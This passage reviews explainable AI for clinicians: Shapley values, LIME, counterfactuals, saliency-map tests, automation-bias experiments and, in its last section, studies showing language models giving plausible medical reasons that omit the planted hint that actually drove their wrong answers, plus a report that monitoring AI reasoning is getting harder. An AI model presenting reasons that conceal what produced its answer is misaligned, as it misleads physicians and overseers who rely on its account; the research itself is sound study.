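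Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanation tools but agree that an explanation has a causal meaning only if the model itself is causal, which most prediction models are not. Some displays are easy to misread as causal. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) tested explanations on ten clinicians, and one example read "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". The calculation shows only that the model gives a lower risk when a lower cholesterol value is entered, but a clinician could reasonably read the statement as the expected benefit of a statin.

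A feature's contribution also does not show that the prediction is right. Shapley values add up to the model's output whether or not that output is correct, so the bar chart for a wrong prediction looks as tidy as the chart for a correct one.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME). This method fits a simple model that approximates the black box's outputs for patients similar to the one being assessed.

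1. The program divides the case into pieces that a person can recognise, such as symptoms or patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many altered copies of the case by removing pieces at random. In an image, it greys them out.
3. It runs the black box on every copy.
4. It fits a weighted sum to the outputs, giving more influence to the copies that are closest to the original.

In symbols, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

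$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black box, $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ lists the pieces it still contains, $\pi_x(z)$ measures its closeness to the original $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a physician whose program diagnoses flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

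LIME's result depends on a chosen setting for what counts as close to the case being explained. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that a poor choice can make LIME pick up noise. It also notes that LIME's weights, unlike Shapley values, do not sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, so a user cannot easily check whether anything is missing.

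Because LIME removes pieces of the input at random, two runs on the same patient can also give different explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested whether explanations change when a developer sorts numerical measurements into ranges. With five or more ranges, the sorting changed LIME's explanations no more than rerunning LIME did. The features at the top of the list stayed in place, which is somewhat reassuring for a physician who reads only the first three.

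*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) converted explanations into predictions to measure how closely they reproduced the black box. Of the four methods tested, SHAP did best and LIME did worst, with an $R^2$ 0.258 lower than SHAP's (1 is a perfect match).

### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For a sepsis score, it might be "with a lactate of 1.8 instead of 4.2, this patient would not have triggered an alert". *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests that physicians may find such contrasts especially useful because they resemble how a person would justify a judgement.

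Physicians can't interpret a list of changed pixel values, so counterfactuals for images need a second network to edit the image itself. This network changes the X-ray as little as possible while bringing the classifier's pneumonia score below the threshold. The physician sees the real and edited X-rays side by side. If a hazy area has cleared in the edited version, the haze probably mattered to the score, but if only a marker in the corner has changed, the classifier may be relying on the marker instead of signs of pneumonia.

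This comparison shows what kind of change in a region affects the score, which a coloured patch cannot show. But it depends on the network that draws the edited image. The editing tool that Cooke and colleagues built often enlarged the heart when it added another disease, so a physician comparing the two images could not tell which change had moved the score. Many different small edits would usually change an output, and the physician sees only the one that the software happened to find.

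### Why two methods can disagree about one patient

Suppose another sepsis model gives a risk of 0.30 if lactate is above 4 and 0.10 otherwise. The patient's lactate is 6. A quarter of the comparison patients have lactate above 4, so their average risk is 0.15.

| Method | What it calculates | Result for lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change | 0 |
| Shapley value | Difference from the average prediction | +0.15 |
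| LIME, using values from 5 to 7 | Best straight line close to the patient | No effect |
| LIME, using values from 2 to 10 | Best straight line over a wider range | Raises the risk |
| Counterfactual | Change that lowers the risk | A lactate of 4 or less |

All five results are correct, but a physician who saw only the gradient would conclude that the model had ignored the lactate, even though only the lactate raised this patient's risk.

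Explanation methods also disagree on real models. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how strongly each method's map concentrated on the chest and compared the results across X-rays. For a DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM and SHAP mostly agreed (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), while LIME agreed weakly with both (0.06 to 0.45). For a vision transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately (0.51 to 0.62), while Grad-CAM agreed weakly with both (0.08 to 0.22). A hospital therefore can't use one method to judge the others without considering the type of network.

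Explanations can also differ between models whose predictions agree. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) applied LIME to three networks that diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Their predictions correlated above 0.99, but their explanations correlated below 0.26. The networks may have used different parts of the scans, though some of the difference could come from LIME itself, which was the only explanation method in the study.

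### Tests of whether a map reflects the network

A map's faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has a correct map to compare it with. Researchers instead change the network or the image and check whether the map changes as it should.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, until no learned weights remained. A map that explains what the network learned should then change drastically. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which produces crisp outlines by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same however many layers were randomized.

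A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels, so they had no real pattern to learn. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. A physician might find such a map of a tumour convincing because it traces the tumour's edges.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of sanity checks depend on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that one and passed. The original failure may be weaker evidence against the method than it first seemed. Even so, passing shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, not that it marks the right pixels.

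The other approach is to delete the parts of the image that a map marks as most important. If the map is faithful, the network's confidence should fall quickly. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven methods this way on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches in steps of 5% and averaged the remaining confidence, so lower numbers are better. The table compares three of the methods with removing patches in random order.

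| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Patches painted white | Patches withheld from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

When the researchers deleted patches of the image by blacking them out, every method did about as well as chance, probably because black squares are unlike anything in the training data and disrupt the network wherever they fall. When they left the patches out of the network's calculation instead, Grad-CAM did clearly better than chance. A vendor could therefore make the same map look faithful or useless by choosing how to delete patches. The network was only moderately accurate (57% correct across three classes), and the methods might rank differently on a more accurate one.

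*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) sets out a gentler test for mammograms, which fills deleted pixels with values estimated from their neighbours. It separately tests whether the classifier uses the lesion, by checking whether filling in the lesion lowers the score more than filling in other tissue. Whether the map is faithful and whether the classifier uses the lesion are easy to confuse, but a faithful map of a network that relies on a shortcut should miss the lesion.

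### Whether a map reveals a wrong answer

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared the maps from seven methods with the areas that radiologists outlined. All seven methods located disease significantly worse than a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best, but it fell furthest behind the human benchmark on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Saporta and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether the errors came from the maps or from the networks.

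Grad-CAM maps from more recent networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai and colleagues checked whether the hottest point of the map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 520 findings on X-rays from Stanford. It did for 57.5% of findings with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer. When radiologists marked a single point themselves, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

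They then tested whether a map can warn a physician that a particular output is wrong, which is what physicians most need from it. They trained both networks on X-rays from the NIH and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For every finding that a network flagged, they calculated how strongly the map concentrated on the chest. If maps reveal errors, maps for false alarms should highlight areas outside the chest more often than maps for correct findings.

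The table gives the results for the DenseNet-121. The last two columns show how well each signal separated correct flags from false alarms, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The confidence signal is how far the score was above the threshold.

| Hospital | Flags that were wrong | Map's concentration on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 64% | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.487 | 0.607 |
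| Hanoi | 57% | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The maps were no better than chance at detecting the model's errors at two of the three sites, and worse than the model's confidence at all three. Adding the map to a confidence-based detector did not meaningfully improve it at any site and made it worse in Hanoi. Maps that concentrated on the chest were slightly more common with errors at the NIH, but more common with correct answers in Hanoi. A physician who learned to recognize suspicious maps at one hospital could therefore be misled at another.

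For networks such as DenseNet-121, a Grad-CAM map can't provide an independent check on the score. The network computes its score by averaging each of its final grids and adding up the weighted averages. Grad-CAM applies the same weights to the same grids without averaging them first, so before negative values become zero, its map simply divides the score among locations in the image.

The study measured whether a map falls on the chest, but not whether it falls on the wrong part of the lung, so a radiologist might catch some errors that this measure misses. The measure also does not show how seeing maps changes physicians' decisions.

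### The critics, and a map for the 68-year-old

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to give physicians transparency or well-founded trust when deciding about an individual patient. One of their objections, which Holm also raises, is that a map shows where the network found something but not what it found.

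A second Grad-CAM map might not help the physician choose between pneumonia and heart failure for the 68-year-old. Suppose the map for the 0.60 pneumonia score has a red patch over the lower right lung. A map for heart failure may show the same patch, because hazy lung can raise the scores for both diagnoses. The heart is blank on the pneumonia map, which could mean that the network ignored its size, or that an enlarged heart counted against pneumonia and the method set the negative value to zero. The map also leaves out anything the patient's record contributed, such as a fever.

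A red patch over the marker in the corner would be more useful, because it would give the physician reason to suspect a shortcut and put less weight on the 0.60. A patch over the lung would not justify putting more weight on it, since the map often looks sensible even when the answer is wrong.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, object to explaining a black box with a second algorithm. The second algorithm can only approximate the first, since a perfect match would make the first unnecessary. The reasons it gives may therefore not be the real reasons for the first algorithm's output, which leaves physicians with what they call "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that after a mistake, an approximate explanation could mislead people investigating the cause. They would rather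 regulators required clinical trials and let users rerun a model with different inputs.

The criticism that an explanation only imitates the network applies best to LIME. A gradient is an exact property of the network, and Shapley values are also exact if there is time to calculate them in full. The usual problem with both is that they don't measure what the physician wanted to know. For the insulin tool, He and colleagues had experts review the explanations and added penalties for those that conflicted with medical knowledge. These penalties change the explanation but not the dosing network, so they could make it harder to see if the network had learned something medically absurd.

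Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection about regions applies mainly to images. If a tool names glucose and body mass index as the main reasons for a prediction, a physician can judge whether those reasons make sense for the patient and report it if they don't.

### Explanations as an audit tool

Both sides see a use for these methods before a model reaches patients. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers can use them to form hypotheses and improve a system. In a talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended them for auditing models for flaws and biases. Cinà and colleagues add that developers could discard a clinically implausible model before paying for a trial.

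Developers can look at hundreds of explanations, notice recurring patterns and test them. Ribeiro and colleagues used a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite a medical case in which the patient's identification number predicted the diagnosis, an error that would be obvious if the number topped a list of reasons.

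*PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 paper on a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, reports an audit of this kind. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and found that 93 focused fully or partly on the lungs or chest. Nine highlighted a visible artifact, something in the image that is not part of the patient's anatomy. With a sample of 100, the true rate of such maps could be anywhere from about 5% to 16%. The network had classified all 100 X-rays correctly, so in those nine cases it may have been right for a bad reason. The review did not include X-rays it had misclassified, where artifacts could be more common.

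Maps that highlight parts of an image are poor at finding shortcuts that affect the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a program that labels sepia photographs as "retro". No selection of patches can explain that label, because the colour is everywhere. Differences in sharpness or contrast between hospitals' X-rays are shortcuts of the same kind.

When a map does point to an artifact, the developer can erase it from the image and run the network again, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on their COVID-19 X-rays. If the score barely changes, the artifact was probably harmless. If the score drops sharply, the network needs retraining.

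## How explanations change physicians' accuracy and trust

Chapagai and colleagues judged each saliency map with a formula. A physician, who knows anatomy and has examined the patient, might judge the maps better. Researchers test this by giving clinicians cases with AI advice, some with explanations, and checking the clinicians' decisions against the correct answers. The most informative experiments include advice the researchers know is wrong.

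### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what a clinician does with the advice. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, researchers count how often clinicians switch to the AI's answer. For a number such as a drug dose, they can calculate the weight on advice, which is how far the clinician moves towards the AI's suggestion:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final decision} - \text{initial decision}}{\text{AI's suggestion} - \text{initial decision}}$$

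A physician who planned 10 units of insulin, saw a suggestion of 14 and ordered 13 has a weight on advice of 3/4, or 0.75.

Clinicians sometimes rely on advice they say they distrust. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues on this discrepancy. If a questionnaire finds that explanations raise trust, that therefore doesn't show that they change or improve decisions.

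More reliance on advice is better only if the advice is right. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Measuring it requires both the rate at which physicians who were initially wrong adopt correct advice and the rate at which physicians who were initially right resist incorrect advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports these rates separately. An explanation can improve one rate and worsen the other.

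### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it does not flag, despite contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Physicians can be just as deferential to people. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from a human expert or an AI.

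In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

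| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience and still got over half of the misleading cases wrong. Screenshots in the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* show that the interface displayed a heatmap of the supposed analysis. The experiment did not compare readers with and without the heatmap, so it doesn't show whether the heatmap made them more or less likely to follow bad advice.

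The radiologists never rated these mammograms without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI flagged an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group probably had only three people, which is too few to conclude that long experience fully protects readers from being misled by the AI.

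Clinicians can also miss disease because the AI did not flag it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Explanations attached to flags cannot help with cancers the AI missed.

### A biased model for breathless patients

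The experiment closest to the 68-year-old's case is a 2023 *JAMA* study by Jabbour and colleagues, who also built the Michigan network for patients with acute respiratory failure. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases based on real patients, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was a cause.

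Each clinician first assessed two cases without AI, with an average accuracy of 73.0%. The next six cases came with a model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate in three of these, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. A random half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap on the X-ray for each prediction.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
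|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | -11.3 | -15.5 to -7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | -9.1 | -13.2 to -4.9 |

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that assigned a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so a physician who saw the bones highlighted instead of the lungs had a reason to doubt the prediction. Yet clinicians who saw such heatmaps were only 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the biased predictions alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

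The heatmaps may have helped a little, since the confidence interval for that difference runs from -2.7 to 7.2 points. But even a 7.2-point benefit would have made up less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased model. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Clinicians can recognize a heatmap on the ribs as a warning only if they know that it should be somewhere else and that a misplaced heatmap is a reason to discount the score.

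### What the reviews found

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen measured whether explanations changed performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six (including the *JAMA* experiment) and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to perform badly when the AI was wrong.

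The review also covers ten studies of trust and related attitudes. Explanations raised them in four studies, lowered them in three and had no effect in three. Lower trust is sometimes a good result, because a useful explanation should reduce trust when the advice is incorrect, as happened in two of the studies.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 medical imaging studies in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* and reported more favourable results. They counted 23 of 34 studies as showing a positive effect on clinical decisions. However, the median study had only ten clinicians, and they rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

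They also count some of the benefit of the AI itself as a benefit of explanations. One of the studies they list as positive tested 35 neurosurgeons on 25 brain MRIs. The surgeons graded tumours with 82.5% accuracy alone, then 87.7% with an AI prediction, and then 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The prediction accounted for 5.2 of the 6 points of improvement, and the other 0.8 could be chance. If every surgeon read every scan, 0.8 points is about 7 of 875 readings. When a map led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

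Ud Din and colleagues found that explanations raised clinicians' trust much more consistently than they protected against AI errors. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and two of those found a benefit. In one of the other four, ten clinicians agreed with the AI 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included errors.

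In one experiment, 92 radiologists made a total of 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps did not reduce their reliance on incorrect suggestions, with or without numerical descriptions of the findings. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the result was not due to an algorithm that explained a network's output incorrectly.

### Sound advice with a faulty explanation

He and colleagues used their insulin-dosing tool to test how much the content of an explanation matters. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the AI's suggested dose, and finally with the suggested dose and its explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart. The researchers measured error against doses chosen by three specialists.

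| Help given | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Clinicians were more accurate with the complete tool than when working alone, mainly because of gains among the four junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience. The extra improvement from the explanation was too small to rule out chance. Senior clinicians became more confident with the tool, although their accuracy barely changed.

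In ten further cases, the researchers kept the AI's dose but scrambled the explanation without telling the clinicians. They matched each item in the patient's record with another item's contribution, and experts checked that the result made no medical sense. The tool's benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, with junior clinicians affected most.

This suggests that at least some clinicians read the explanations, since a display they ignored would have had no effect. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who kept the right dose but became less sure of it would have scored lower. Losing confidence is a reasonable response to a nonsensical explanation, but the combined score does not distinguish it from the more serious mistake of abandoning a good dose.

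### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies could come from differences in how often the AI was wrong. Suppose a physician and a model disagree about 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, and an explanation persuades the physician to adopt the model's answer in 20 of them, regardless of whether the model is right. If the model is right in 80% of the disagreements, 16 of the switches correct an error and 4 create one, a net gain of 12 correct diagnoses. If the model is right in only 30%, 6 switches correct an error and 14 create one, a net loss of 8. A study of the first model would find the explanation useful and a study of the second would find it harmful, although in neither case did it help the physician tell good advice from bad.

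*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations improved clinicians' accuracy, but every piece of advice in the experiment was correct, so anything that made clinicians more willing to agree would have raised their scores. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly interprets the wider clinical evidence as showing that explanations change how much weight clinicians give to advice but do not necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

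The *JAMA* figures allow a rough estimate of how often advice would have to be biased to cancel the benefit of good advice. Without heatmaps, the standard model added 2.9 points and the biased one removed 11.3, so gains and losses balance when about 20% of cases come with biased advice (2.9/14.2). With heatmaps, the gain was 4.4 points and the loss 9.1, so they balance at about 33% (4.4/13.5). Heatmaps might therefore make the tool worth using in more settings, but the difference between 20% and 33% depends on changes so small that they could be due to chance.

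An explanation also has to contain something that could expose the error. A heatmap that highlights the ribs can do this, but one that highlights the 68-year-old's lung would fit either diagnosis. More detail does not always help. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. The clinicians found the more detailed versions harder to understand and were less accurate with them than with the simplest AI display.

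Explanations that ask the physician to compare alternatives may work better. In one small study in the same review, showing ten clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis improved their accuracy. In another, showing 16 clinicians similar past cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. The strongest study Ud Din and colleagues cite for this approach had 118 participants, who preferred edited images to coloured maps and reported more trust in them. But the participants were not medical experts, and their satisfaction is weak evidence of whether a radiologist would catch an error.

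Clinicians may not make the effort to check an explanation. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* attributes much over-reliance to people using quick rules of thumb instead of working through the explanation. An eye-tracking study of physicians, cited by Ud Din and colleagues, found that they spent no more time looking at explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Time pressure could make this worse. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a time limit reduced clinicians' accuracy when they worked alone, but not when they had AI to rely on. Relying on AI under time pressure helps if the model is good, but clinicians have little time to question it if it isn't.

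Junior physicians have more to gain from a good model, but they also have less knowledge to help them recognise a bad one. In the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two. Experts tended to trust the AI less, which protects them from bad advice but also leads them to reject some good advice, as with the physician whose overrides reduced the number of correct decisions from 90 to 87.

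Physicians experienced with a disease do not necessarily use explanations of AI outputs well. In one study in the review, experts who considered the explanations useful performed worse. In another, experts benefited from explanations when the AI was uncertain, but non-experts did not.

### What intensive-care clinicians say earns their trust

Interviews can show what clinicians look for in an explanation, but not whether the explanation helps them. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. They asked about a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will trigger the hospital's early warning system.

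Twelve of the 14 said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking. Eleven mentioned using it and seeing it perform well, and nine wanted evidence that it worked, in some cases from a hospital like theirs. Six considered accurate predictions more important than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor, because staff would still have to find out what was wrong with the patient.

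Trusting a model because it agrees with the physician is risky, since both can make the same mistake. An explanation that conflicts with the physician's view might be more useful, and four participants valued plausible explanations that could either support or challenge what they thought.

Rahman and colleagues also showed the clinicians cases where two explanation methods disagreed. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that set off the alarm, while the second method's three factors did not include it. For another patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently. Most participants were not troubled by these conflicts as long as the alert was correct. One senior doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion.

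This tolerance had limits. Three participants worried that ambiguous factors would cause confusion, and the same senior doctor said that information out of context could be enough "to make me less certain". Participants also expected to lose trust in a tool that gave too many false alarms.

Every alert in the exercise was correct, but clinicians on a ward have to decide whether to act before they know if the patient will deteriorate. They therefore cannot ignore a conflict between explanations on the grounds that the alert is right. None of the participants had used an AI-driven decision support tool at work, so their answers describe how they expect to behave.

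The participants thought that explanations mattered most for junior staff and people new to a tool, and less once the tool had proved reliable. Emphasizing explanations early on is a sensible way to introduce a reliable system, but the insulin study found that junior clinicians were also the most vulnerable to faulty explanations, so the people who want explanations most may be the least able to check them.

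### From written cases to hospital wards

Only 2 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in clinical practice. Twelve used simulated AI, as Dratsch and colleagues did, and only one tracked how clinicians' use of AI changed over time. None gave clinicians feedback on their performance, although people normally adjust their trust in a tool when they learn how often it has been right.

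Physicians working from a written case also lack options they would have on the ward. The 68-year-old's physician could listen to the lungs again, order another test or ask a colleague, and would face the consequences of a mistake. These differences could make physicians more careful on the ward than in an experiment.

Errors are also far more common in the experiments than they should be in practice. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' test cases, and half of the AI predictions in the *JAMA* experiment came from a biased model. Clinicians may have less reason to look for errors if they are rare, but months of working with one tool might teach them where it tends to fail. Experiments that last a few dozen cases cannot show which effect is stronger.

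In some hospitals, clinicians have relied too little on AI. Jackson and colleagues cite two deployments in which clinicians rejected AI recommendations that conflicted with their initial judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. Ud Din and colleagues describe an emergency department where 45 physicians received an accurate model's predictions for COVID-19 pneumonia, with Grad-CAM maps, during their normal work but did not change their diagnoses. In a three-centre study, by contrast, a tool with real-time explanations improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound.

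Long-term use of AI may also affect how well clinicians perform without it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies performed without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their centres introduced an AI detector, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. If the endoscopists' skills did decline, they would also have become less able to notice when the detector missed something.

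## Reasons and citations written by language models

Heatmaps and bar charts leave the physician to work out why the highlighted evidence matters. A language model can put its reasons into sentences. If the 68-year-old's physician types in the findings and asks why the model favours pneumonia over heart failure, it will reply in clinical terms, perhaps mentioning a fever and a high white cell count, and it will answer follow-up questions. The physicians Teach and Shortliffe surveyed in 1981 wanted something very like this, and MYCIN offered a crude version when a user typed WHY.

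MYCIN printed the rules it had used, but a language model has no such rules to print. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. When a physician asks for reasons, the model produces them the same way it produced the answer. Training has made it good at writing text that resembles medical reasoning, and this text can be sensible, even correct, without describing how the model calculated its answer.

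Developers often have the model write out its steps before it answers, a technique called *chain-of-thought*. The model calculates its answer from text that includes these steps, so they can affect the answer. But they may make no difference if the question alone already makes one answer far more probable than the others.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) separates an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility and utility. Plausibility is whether people find the explanation coherent and understandable, and utility is whether it helps them reach a goal, such as a more accurate decision. A language model's reasons are nearly always plausible, so a physician can infer little from their plausibility about whether they are faithful or useful.

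### Whether the written reasons affect the answer

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the question and seeing whether the answer and the reasons change with it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025. They drew on methods from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a general critique of treating a model's written reasons as an explanation.

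The models answered 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and got 86% to 92% right. For each step of its reasoning, a model had to quote the words in the question that the step relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Blacking out a quotation changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

This is weaker evidence against the reasons than it sounds, because medical cases often contain more evidence than a diagnosis needs. One of the sample questions describes a baby with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in the white blood cells. Together these suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. A specialist who named the silver hair as a reason would be telling the truth, even though they would probably give the same diagnosis without it. Afolabi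 and colleagues accept that deleting one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

Another of their tests gives stronger evidence because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models picked that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time. GPT-5's and Gemini's almost never did, so a reader would have seen only medical reasons for an answer that the hint had produced.

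A physician could give such a hint by accident. If the physician types "I suspect heart failure" before asking for a diagnosis, the model may diagnose heart failure and give reasons drawn from the patient's findings, without mentioning the suspicion. A suspicion is a weaker cue than a statement of the correct answer, so the effect may well be smaller. But the physician would probably take the reply as independent support for the diagnosis.

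*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a deletion test on six other models with 150 exam questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and removing one of them from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The figure was lower for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then rationalise them. A simpler explanation is that removing one finding is less likely to change a well-supported answer than a guess. Some changes may also be random, since the models did not always give the same answer when asked the same question ten times.

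In the same study, pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they named. Differences in wording probably account for much of the gap, because even a single model named largely different concepts each time it answered the same question. Still, if a physician asks a second model to confirm an answer and it agrees, the two answers may not be based on the same evidence.

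In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical questions by replacing "acute" with "chronic", negating a finding, or changing the patient's age or sex. When they changed a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness to ask about chronic mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the reasoning.

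An unchanged answer was usually acceptable, since two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed. It is more worrying that the reasoning so often did not mention the edit, although a good physician might also leave out a patient's age when it has no bearing on the question. Xu and colleagues also deleted steps from the models' reasoning or altered key words in it, then let the models continue. Accuracy barely changed, and the models did no worse when they answered without writing any steps. Most of these models are small or old, so the 72.9% is weak evidence about the best ones available now. People monitor AI systems partly by reading their reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

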